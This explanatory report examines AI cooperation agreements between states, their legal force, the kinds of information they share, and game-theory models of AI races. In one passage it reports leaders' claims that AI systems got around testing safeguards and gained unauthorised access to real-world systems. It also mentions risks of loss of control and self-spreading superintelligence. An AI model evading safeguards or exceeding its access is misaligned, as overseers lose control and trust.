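# AI cooperation agreements between states: how sharing information supports joint development and feeds the race

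## What is an AI cooperation agreement, and what does it mean to call AI development a race?

An AI cooperation agreement is a document in which two or more states set out what they intend to do together on artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom and Norway signed one in Oslo on 12 November 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, and the Norwegian minister for digitalisation, Torgeir Micaelsen, committed their governments "to explore" collaboration in six areas. The two countries may host computing hardware for AI together, and a British defence unit, Taskforce RAID, and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI will look for military AI systems that they could develop and test jointly. On safety, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced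 AI models and studies their risks, is to share good practice in testing with its partner AI Norway, and the two sides are to exchange knowledge of the capabilities and dangers of advanced AI systems. The rest is mostly discussion of international rules, research policy, and the ways AI may combine with quantum technology, biotechnology and robotics.

The paired institutes are a little mismatched. *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*, a Norwegian government speech to Japanese and Norwegian firms, describes AI Norway's job as helping organisations that do not know where to start with AI, through guidance and a regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting for trying out new systems). This work is quite different from testing the world's most capable models for dangerous abilities.

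These promises are soft, since a government can explore a joint project and never start it. The ministers made all the cooperation subject to each country's laws, policies and available resources, and added that the statement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. They also provided no way for either government to check what the other has done, beyond an intention to stay in regular contact.

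### Treaties, memoranda and the word "binding"

States can cooperate more firmly than this, and the firmest form is a treaty. The House of Commons Information Office's *Treaties* (2010) follows the Vienna Convention in defining a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty binds its parties, who must carry it out in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. If one side of a two-party treaty violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the other side may suspend or end it.

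Most AI agreements take looser forms. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed statement of what the parties intend to do, usually without legal force. The UK government (2024) announced one with the United States in April 2024, under which the two countries would develop tests for the most advanced AI models. A joint declaration or joint statement serves a similar purpose but is more ceremonial. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine, from August 2026, opens in the names of the Ukrainian president and the British prime minister. These agreements are bilateral, meaning between two states. Multilateral agreements, among three or more, include the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which ten countries and the European Union backed. Some cooperation takes the form of a standing network, in which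 agencies work together on a continuing basis. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) places the partnership within a "growing network" of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies such as AISI.

Government lawyers carefully use different vocabulary for binding and non-binding texts. *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, guidance from the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), lists the terms in two columns. Parties to a treaty "shall" do things and the treaty "enters into force", while participants in a memorandum "will" do things and the memorandum "comes into effect". In the ministry's model MoU, the participants settle disputes by consultation, without going to a tribunal, and either may leave on six months' notice. The guidance also puts "agreed" in the treaty column, as does *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the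 types of provisions* (Hill, 2024), a set of slides by a treaty lawyer who advises the British foreign ministry. By the standards of both lists, the British and Norwegian ministers used the wrong word when they "agreed" to remain in regular contact.

The stray verb almost certainly changes nothing. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reported on draft conclusions from the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that works on codifying international law. Under the draft, an agreement is binding if its participants intended it to be, and an express clause denying legal force is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not. The clause might not be enough if other provisions contradicted it, but one verb hardly does that. A document's title is much weaker evidence of intent. Hill notes that some states use the title "memorandum of understanding"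 for texts they intend to be binding. Fife gave the example of *Somalia v. Kenya*, in which the International Court of Justice did not treat such a title as decisive.

Legal form also affects who can scrutinise an agreement. According to the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*, the British government must normally lay a treaty that needs ratification before both Houses for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay it indefinitely by repeatedly voting against it. Ministers need not tell Parliament about a memorandum, even one that contains significant commitments, including financial ones. The UK does not usually publish its memoranda or register them with the United Nations, according to the Inner Temple Library's *FAQs Researching Treaties*. The government did publish the Norwegian statement, but any public count of AI agreements probably misses some.

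A binding agreement can be weaker than it sounds, though. The Vienna Convention's remedy for a serious breach is to release the injured state from its own promises, which does little to help a state that fell behind because it kept them. Whether a government honours an AI agreement, binding or not, depends a good deal on what it would gain by breaking it, which depends on the kind of competition it thinks it is in.

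### When competition becomes a race

Firms and states all want better AI models than their competitors have. This ordinary competition becomes a race when being first is worth so much that competitors give up safety, or some other good, for speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Armstrong and colleagues (2016) with a formal model of how the value of being first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

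*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) simplifies the race into a game for pairs of volunteers. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moves a player forward one step, while Unsafe moves them one and a half and earns them more in that round. At the end, a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback. The chance of a setback grows with the share of Unsafe choices the player has made, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a one-in-five chance of stopping after each round, so players can't know in advance when it will end.

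Three terms from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, describe this situation. A *payoff* is what a player gets from a given combination of choices. The third column below shows the payoffs for one round of this game, taken from *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how AI language models play it. The fourth column shows a made-up variation in which every Unsafe choice also does harm that lowers *both* players' payoffs by 1.

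| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Player's payoff in one round | Same, if each Unsafe choice costs both players 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Safe | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.0 | 0.0 |

A *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff for a player, given what the rival does. In the third column, Unsafe is the best response whether the rival plays Safe (2.4 against 1.0) or Unsafe (2.0 against 0.6). A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice, and here the only one is for both to play Unsafe. By these payoffs alone, both players do better when both play Unsafe (2.0 each) than when both play Safe (1.0 each). The danger in the experiment comes from the setback at the end, which the round-by-round payoffs leave out.

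In the fourth column, Unsafe is still the best response to either choice (1.4 against 1.0, and 0.0 against −0.4), so both players choose it and get 0.0, when they could have had 1.0 each by holding back together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it arises depends on the size of the harm. If each Unsafe choice reduced each player's payoff by less than 0.5, they would do better racing together than holding back together. If it reduced each payoff by more than 1.4, Safe would be the best response to either choice, and the race would stop without an agreement. An agreement to hold back can therefore improve on the result of self-interest only when the harm is between those two figures.

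It also matters who suffers the harm. In the volunteers' game a reckless player endangers only their own winnings, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, a cautious firm also bears the risk of its rival's haste. In their model, two AI firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing), while safety knowledge advances at its own fixed rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms face the chance of a disaster that ends the profits of both. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model about companies but think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

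Whether the United States and China are racing is disputed. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* but doubt that a race is under way. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public conduct to suggest that it is trying to beat America to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The US government has itself repeatedly loosened its export controls, the rules that require a licence to sell advanced AI chips abroad, which is odd for a country in a race. Rendall et al. worry that China may start to race if the belief that it is already racing spreads. This fits game theory, in which players respond to the payoffs they believe they face. A government convinced that coming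 second would be ruinous will race whether or not it is right.

### Four kinds of information

If beliefs can start a race, then what states tell each other matters, and a promise to "share information" can cover very different things.

Capability information is knowledge of how far a competitor has progressed, for instance that a company's unreleased model can already finish a week's programming without help. In October 2026, Britain and Canada promised regular exchanges on the capabilities of frontier AI (the most advanced models of the day). The text appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

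Know-how is whatever lets the receiver build more capable AI, such as training data, code, finished models or chips. Ukraine, for example, is sharing training data with Britain. According to 10 Downing Street's release *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, British developers will train AI models on Avengers AI Labs, a database of recordings from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield.

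Safety information helps prevent harm from AI. It includes test methods, protective techniques and incident reports. An incident report might explain how an AI assistant forwarded a customer's private emails to a stranger and what stopped it from happening again. The British government is considering a law that would make companies report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

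Compliance information is evidence that a party is doing what it promised. Records from a data centre might show, for example, that nobody had used its chips for a training run larger than a treaty allowed. According to Rendall and colleagues, a key issue with any international limit on AI development is whether states could verify it and would accept the monitoring required. The British and Norwegian ministers did not promise each other any compliance information, and they may not have needed to, since they had so little to comply with.

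One piece of work can produce all four kinds of information. If AISI measures how good a new model is at breaking into computer networks, the test procedure is safety information and the model's score is capability information. The techniques the testers used to get the best performance from the model may be know-how, because another developer could use them to improve its own model. If the company had promised to hold back any model that scored above some limit, the score is also compliance information. The ministers in Oslo covered at least two of the four when they wrote of exchanging knowledge of the "capabilities and risks" of advanced AI.

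The clause could therefore have quite different effects depending on who signs it and what they share. If allies such as Britain and Norway pool data, hardware and test results, both can build things that neither would have built alone, and neither has much to fear from the other's success. Sharing is riskier between rivals. A government that learns its rival is further behind than it had feared can slow down and test its systems properly. If it learns that the rival is level or slightly ahead, it may decide it has no time for that and hurry, even if the rival meant the disclosure to be reassuring.

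## What have states agreed, and what do the texts bind them to do?

On 1 April 2024 Britain and the United States signed a memorandum linking their new AI safety institutes, the first formal partnership of its kind. They had announced the institutes five months earlier, in the month of the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), an official summary of the memorandum, the institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluating models, do technical research together and share information across the breadth of their activities. It would be hard to tell whether they had done most of this, but they also plan at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, which could be checked. Choosing a public model was cautious, because anybody can test one and neither government would learn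 much about what the other's companies had not yet released.

The two governments also made all this sharing subject to national laws "and contracts". The mention of contracts probably matters a lot, because an institute generally needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model, and the company can ask for confidentiality in return. If it does, the institutes could not freely promise each other to share the most valuable things they might learn.

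The announcements made the deal sound firmer than it was. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* listed "expert personnel exchanges" among the ways the institutes would build shared capabilities, but in the memorandum they only intended to *explore* such exchanges. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, later wrote in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that the institutes had pledged to share evaluation datasets for frontier models, but the official summary contains no such pledge. People who follow these agreements through press releases will tend to think states have agreed to more than they have.

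### How the agreements spread

Britain later made similar arrangements with other countries. The ITU lists a memorandum with Singapore in November 2024 and a partnership with Canada in June 2025, which also brought in the Canadian AI company Cohere. Australia followed in May 2026, when its AI Safety Institute was still "currently being established", according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Under the memorandum, Britain and Australia aim to share information on emerging AI capabilities and risks, exchange good practice in testing, and do joint research on measuring and managing risk. They also plan to support an international network of government testing bodies. The overview includes no budget, staff numbers or way of checking progress.

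China's agreements are mostly about building and using AI. Lingua Sinica, a publication that tracks China's cooperation agreements abroad, reports that China's economic planning agency signed a memorandum with Brazilian government bodies on 5 July 2025 to set up a centre for applying AI. The centre is meant to provide open-source services, train people and connect the two countries' industries. In February 2025, the Chinese region of Guangxi agreed to open a similar centre with Laos. Guangxi officials said they hoped to repeat the arrangement across Southeast Asia and help countries there develop AI models under their own control. Because Laos is so far behind China in AI, the know-how will presumably flow almost entirely from China to Laos.

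Some agreements seem to owe as much to diplomacy as to technology. Israel and Azerbaijan signed a memorandum on 3 February 2026 that covers supercomputing, civilian uses of AI, training and joint research. The Jerusalem Post (2026) attributed the timing to Israel's wish for closer ties with Azerbaijan, a mainly Muslim country on Iran's border, as tension with Iran grew. A government may get most of what it wants from such a memorandum by signing it, whether or not the technical cooperation follows.

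Ukraine and Denmark reached a more concrete agreement in November 2026. Interfax-Ukraine reports that the two defence ministers signed a letter of intent to exchange experience and work on new military systems using battlefield data. The letter only states plans, but a separate agreement between Ukraine's defence ministry and the Danish Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Defence gives Denmark access to Avengers Labs, the Ukrainian platform for training AI models that British developers are also to use.

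Larger groups of states have signed looser texts. Seventeen countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, a research agenda that covers access to data, computing power and the integrity of research (Daws, *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research*, October 2026). The United States started a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its supporters grew from 47 states to 58 by the end of 2024, and they set up three working groups to put it into practice. The largest group, more than eighty states and organisations including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The United States and Britain had declined to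 sign the declaration at the previous summit, in Paris.

States are also founding more formal groupings. In July 2026, 29 countries agreed to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States leads another grouping, Pax Silica, which works on supply chains.

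### What the texts cover

The table compares seven of these agreements with the one treaty among them. "None reported" means the official summaries and news accounts mention none, so an unpublished text could contain some.

| Parties | Date | Kinds of information | Money or staff | Legal force | Means of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK and United States | April 2024 | Capability, safety | None; may explore staff exchanges | Not binding | None reported |
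| China (Guangxi) and Laos | February 2025 | Know-how | A joint centre; no sum reported | Unclear | None reported |
| China and Brazil | July 2025 | Know-how | A joint centre; no sum reported | Memorandum, probably not binding | None reported |
| Israel and Azerbaijan | February 2026 | Know-how | None reported | Memorandum, probably not binding | None reported |
| Australia and UK | May 2026 | Capability, safety | None reported | Memorandum, probably not binding | None reported |
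| UK and Norway | November 2026 | Capability, safety, perhaps know-how | None; depends on available resources | Expressly not binding | None |
| Ukraine and Denmark | November 2026 | Know-how | None reported; Denmark gains access to a training platform | Letter of intent, plus a separate access agreement | None reported |
| Council of Europe convention (21 signatories) | September 2024 | Safety, compliance | Parties from outside the Council must help fund meetings | Binding, once in force | Periodic reports and national oversight bodies |

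The kind of information states share depends a good deal on which institutions do the work. Safety institutes share test methods and findings about what models can do, while ministries of defence, science or economic planning mostly share know-how. This suggests that "cooperation on AI" covers at least two quite different activities, and that a government can pursue both at once with little contact between its safety officials and its industrial planners.

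Compliance information appears only in the treaty. The safety agreements treat capability and safety information as one subject. This is probably harmless among allies, but governments copy each other's wording, and the same clause would commit the United States and China to a much more delicate exchange.

### Nobody has a full count

There appears to be no complete count of AI agreements between states, and the closest databases all track something else. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely used annual survey, covers national strategies, laws and public spending but has no section on agreements between governments. AGORA, an archive run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, holds more than 1,000 AI laws, regulations and standards. Most of these bind people and companies, so the archive is a poor guide to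 what governments have promised each other.

The OECD's *Declaration of Cooperation on AI* page is part of a database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, includes some cooperation declarations in the database, and the entries have a field for whether a measure is binding. The OECD calls the database a "living repository" that grows as entries come in, so its total is not a count of all the agreements in the world.

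The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, has mapped AI infrastructure partnerships with over 160 foreign governments. The map combines the dealings of American firms, Chinese state-funded groups and international organisations, so the figure is not a count of agreements between states. A government could appear on the map because a cloud company had built a data centre in its country.

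The most careful count comes from AidData, a research group that tracks development finance, and the RAND Corporation. They searched an existing dataset of Chinese development finance and found 155 AI projects in 51 countries that Chinese official institutions funded between 2000 and 2017. They sorted the projects into applications and infrastructure. Counting funded projects has an advantage over counting announcements because funding leaves records. But it would miss almost all the agreements in the table above, because hardly any of them involve a stated sum and the data end years before the first one.

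Nobody can say with confidence what share of AI agreements is binding. It is probably very small, and lists compiled from public sources will tend to overstate it because so many memoranda are unpublished.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law contrasts most clearly with these non-binding texts. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU), opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field.

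The parties must make sure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, if a city council used an AI system to decide who gets housing support, someone it turned down should be able to get enough information to contest the decision and have an authority to complain to. Governments must also have a system for managing risks, with testing before first use "where appropriate", and must consider whether to ban particular uses.

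States have more freedom over private companies. Each party must address the risks that companies create, but can choose between applying the convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page, Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine opted for other measures. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect. "Exemption" is a little strong, as governments may not ignore companies, but a state that wanted to do very little probably could.

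The exclusions matter more for a race. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A race between states would take place mostly in military projects and unreleased models, so the convention would barely affect it even if every major power joined.

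Article 25 is an exception. It says the parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and the drafters applied this duty to research as well. A government that learned an unreleased commercial model was unusually good at manipulating voters would therefore have at least some legal duty to tell the other parties. None of the memoranda contains a binding promise like this to share safety information. But the words "as appropriate" leave a lot to the government's judgement, and it could withhold the finding if it treated it as a national security matter.

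The convention also has a mild way of checking compliance. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report its actions to the Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the member governments. Each must also assign one or more independent domestic bodies to oversee compliance. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but there is no court, inspection or penalty. The reports give governments some information about each other's compliance, but each government writes its own.

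None of this is in operation yet. A signature shows support for a treaty, but a state becomes bound by ratifying it, which means formally consenting after any approval its constitution requires. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. Fifteen member states have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so if four more governments ratified in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

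The EU took twenty months to ratify the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, even though having already passed the AI Act made ratification easy. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The United States and Britain signed on the first day but have not ratified it.

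China cannot sign the convention, which is open only to Council members, the EU and the other states that helped to draft it. Once the convention has entered into force, China could join by invitation if every existing party agreed.

Signing does have some effect in the meantime. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), published by the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who points out that the Vienna Convention already requires signatories to avoid acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose. Jimoh calls the AI convention "expressive hard law" because governments gain a reputation for supporting a binding treaty before the mechanisms that would hold them to it are in operation. That seems a fair description, since Britain and America have so far taken on little more in practice under this treaty than they did in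 their memorandum.

### Why governments choose texts that do not bind them

Speed is the most obvious reason to choose a memorandum over a treaty. The British–American memorandum took effect immediately, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*, about five months after the two governments had announced their institutes. The Council of Europe began work towards its convention in 2019 and started drafting and negotiating in 2022, but seven years after the work began, the treaty is still not in force. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because much of that time went on getting dozens of states to agree, and two governments could presumably write a treaty faster. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, notes that some proponents favour a treaty between two states as more feasible in the short term.

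A memorandum also spares governments ratification, which can involve a parliamentary vote, negotiations among ministries and new domestic law. The delay is a bigger problem than usual for AI, because a treaty clause about testing methods could easily be obsolete before a legislature approved it, whereas two institutes can change their methods by talking to each other.

On paper, the Council of Europe convention is quicker to leave than a memorandum based on the Australian government's model, although people often say that non-binding texts are easier to leave. A party can leave the convention for any reason by giving notice, which takes effect in three to four months, compared with six months under the model memorandum. In practice, a government that loses interest in a memorandum can stop cooperating without formally withdrawing, so it never has to announce that it is abandoning a human-rights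 treaty.

Portfolio suggests that governments are also wary of the Conference of the Parties because it would interpret the convention and, over time, build up common expectations that narrow their freedom to regulate. That would be especially unwelcome if their competitors had not accepted similar obligations. This is a race dynamic, in which each government might accept a shared limit but none wants to accept it first.

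The main criticism of non-binding agreements is that they commit states to very little. After the British–American deal, GZERO Media remarked that the two countries had not said exactly how they would cooperate. More than two years later, the memoranda still rarely include a budget, a deadline or a staffing figure, and without those an outsider can't easily tell success from neglect. The agreements also depend on who is in office. Both governments that signed in April 2024 had lost power by the following January. Their successors have since published a broader technology memorandum, which covers nuclear power and quantum computing as well as AI and, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports, refers to AI's "limitless opportunities". The new governments were free to shift the emphasis, and could also have dropped the subject.

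Some critics want much firmer commitments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* includes a proposal by Miotti and Wasil for a United Nations treaty that would cap the computing power used for advanced AI, with an international organisation to monitor and enforce the cap. To anyone who thinks such a cap is necessary, a promise to share good practice is nearly irrelevant, and possibly harmful if it lets governments claim they are dealing with the problem.

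Defenders reply that the agreements build working contacts. Officials who have run tests together know whom to call when something goes wrong and are more likely to believe each other. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* makes a related case for expanding the many existing efforts instead of consolidating them. The argument has some merit, since Australia's new institute can use British methods and contacts instead of starting from scratch, and it would have gained little from waiting for a treaty. But the benefit of such contacts is hard to see from outside, and officials have every reason to say they value them. Joint model tests that taught the institutes something useful would be better evidence.

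The critics and the defenders are mostly thinking of different promises. Allies who share test methods have little reason to cheat, since neither loses much if the other's models become safer, so a text without legal force will serve them nearly as well as a treaty. But when states promise to slow down or to withhold a dangerous model, each could gain by breaking the promise while the other keeps it, and a memorandum would give very little protection. The Council of Europe convention would hardly give more, since its drafters excluded defence, national security and most unreleased models.

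## Does the fact that AI crosses borders make cooperation worth a state's while?

The usual argument for signing AI agreements is that AI crosses borders. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that many risks of AI are "inherently international in nature, and so are best addressed through international cooperation". Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, told the summit that AI "transcends national boundaries", according to ADS's *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*. Officials who otherwise disagree were still making the point in 2026. CNews' *Дмитрий Григоренко* (2026) reports that Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, told a Moscow forum in October 2026 that AI is extraterritorial while every country's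 law is territorial. A month earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called global cooperation "indispensable", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

The weak point in the Bletchley sentence is "and so", because a problem can be international without any particular state gaining much by helping to solve it, as decades of climate talks suggest. Whether a state gains from cooperating depends on what crosses the border, and the speeches tend to treat several different things as one.

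### What crosses a border and what stays behind it

AI models and services reach users abroad: someone in Nairobi can use a chatbot that runs in Virginia, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Grigorenko's complaint was mostly about this cross-border reach, because national rules for the same product can contradict each other. That is a decent reason to align rules, but it has little to do with a race. Two states with conflicting labelling laws suffer some inconvenience, but neither becomes less safe because the other got ahead.

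Harm also crosses borders, which matters much more. Turobov, Coyle and Harding point out in *Moving beyond competition* that powerful models are becoming available to groups with little infrastructure of their own. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri expects frontier models to be able to guide modestly funded groups through making a biological weapon, and an epidemic that began this way would not stay in the country that trained the model. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligent system could spread copies of itself through the internet. By September 2026, some leaders thought milder versions of the problem had arrived. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They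 asked governments to share reports of serious incidents.

Research and supply chains are shared too. Researchers move between countries, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. People often cite this interdependence as a reason to cooperate, but it can also lead to conflict. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Any state that controls a scarce input can also threaten to withhold it.

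The objection to this argument is that AI is quite territorial. A data centre sits on a country's land, draws power from its grid and is subject to its courts. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. Governments also behave as if borders matter. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), the two countries set out to build "sovereign AI capacity" and depend less on foreign technology. The New Delhi summit declaration pairs international cooperation with respect for national sovereignty, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. Grigorenko himself went on to describe how differently the United States, China, the EU and others regulate this supposedly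 borderless technology, and Russia has just passed a law to support its own national models.

The objection is right about the inputs to AI but mostly irrelevant to its harms. Norway's government can close a data centre in Norway but not one in Nevada, even if the model running there might hurt Norwegians. Territorial control also helps the case for agreements, because a government can only promise restraint on behalf of companies it can restrain.

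It also shows that promises from the United States and China matter most, because the two hold about nine-tenths of the computing capacity. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that neither signed the September call. Leaders from 31 countries joined a follow-up meeting in October, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), but most of those countries are hardly racing, so they have little to give up.

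### How a shared disaster changes the incentives

Suppose two rival states must each choose to race or hold back. The numbers here are invented only to illustrate the logic. Winning alone is worth 1 to a state, losing 0, and ending level 0.5. If one state races, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that reduces each state's outcome by D. If both race, the chance is 15%, and if neither does, it is zero. A state that races alone then expects 1 − 0.1D while its rival expects −0.1D, and if both race, each expects 0.5 − 0.15D.

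| This state | Rival | Chance of disaster | Payoff if D = 3 | Payoff if D = 8 | Payoff if D = 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Races | Holds back | 10% | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Holds back | Races | 10% | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Races | Races | 15% | 0.05 | −0.7 | −1.3 |

When D is 3, each state does better by racing, whether its rival cooperates (0.7 against 0.5) or races (0.05 against −0.3). Both therefore race and get 0.05 each, although both would get 0.5 if they cooperated. This is again the prisoner's dilemma, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

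When D is 8, a state does better by holding back if its rival holds back (a payoff of 0.5 versus 0.2) and by racing if its rival races (−0.7 versus −0.8). Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both states hold back and one where both race.

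When D is 12, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

A state's incentive to race changes at D = 5 and D = 10. Racing always gains a state half a point, by turning either a draw into a win or a loss into a draw. Starting a race adds ten percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile only if 0.1D is less than 0.5, meaning D is below 5. Joining a race the rival has already started adds only five percentage points, so it is worthwhile until D reaches 10.

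What information can achieve therefore depends on D. If D is 3 and a state learns for certain that its rival is holding back, it will still race and collect 0.7. An agreement would have to reduce the payoff from cheating by more than 0.2, which reassurance cannot do. If D is 12, neither state needs reassurance. Assurance about the rival's conduct can be enough only in the middle case, where it need not be complete. A state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than 10/D − 1, which is one in four when D is 8 and two in three when D is 6.

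Spillover encourages restraint less than the speeches suggest. It makes an agreement more valuable, but it makes holding back alone less attractive. If each racer ran a 10% risk of a disaster that stayed within its own borders, then with D at 8 a state would hold back whatever its rival did, because racing would add 0.8 in expected harm for a gain of 0.5. When the harm crosses borders, a state that holds back while its rival races still faces the 10% risk. Racing too would add only 0.4 in expected harm, less than the 0.5 gain, so it races.

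The middle case also assumes that the second racer adds less risk than the first, which nobody has measured. If both racing meant a 20% chance of disaster, both boundaries would fall at D = 5 and the stag hunt would disappear. If it meant 25%, each state would want to do the opposite of the other when D was between about 3.3 and 5. The assumption makes sense if the risk depends on how carefully the winner built its system, since there is only one winner. But the second racer could add more risk than the first if each state's haste frightens the other into cutting more corners.

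### Is racing in a state's own interest?

Two recent papers on races to very advanced AI argue that governments are probably closer to the stag hunt than they think. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, then revise one payoff at a time. Only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter.

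| Step in the argument | Neither races | Races alone | Holds back alone | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing raises catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation reduces the risks | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Haste lowers the payoff for a mutual race because it raises several risks at once, including loss of control over AI, misuse by whoever wins, and preventive war by whoever fears losing. Technical safety research would solve only some of these. Others need laws and diplomacy, which can't speed up much to match the pace of AI development. Haste also hurts safety research. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one arrives. Many safety tests are also of little use if the developer isn't willing to stop when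 it fails one.

The fact that AI crosses borders lowers the payoff for winning the race because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. A small lead may not be enough, and a rival could steal the model, train its own on the model's outputs or sabotage the data centre. Leads can also shrink quickly, and Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

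The argument depends heavily on the last row. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant choice by the third row, but in that row it still gives the same payoff as holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and a better one if the rival races (1 against 0). A cautious government would still race. The game becomes a stag hunt only in the last row, where they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation reduces the risks and perhaps the tension. Someone who doubts that an agreement would hold has no reason to accept the higher payoff.

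Their case would be stronger if they counted the added danger when only one state races, not just when both do, because a disaster that one racer causes would hurt both states. In the worked example above, this shared harm produces a stag hunt once D passes 5, even without any extra benefit from cooperation.

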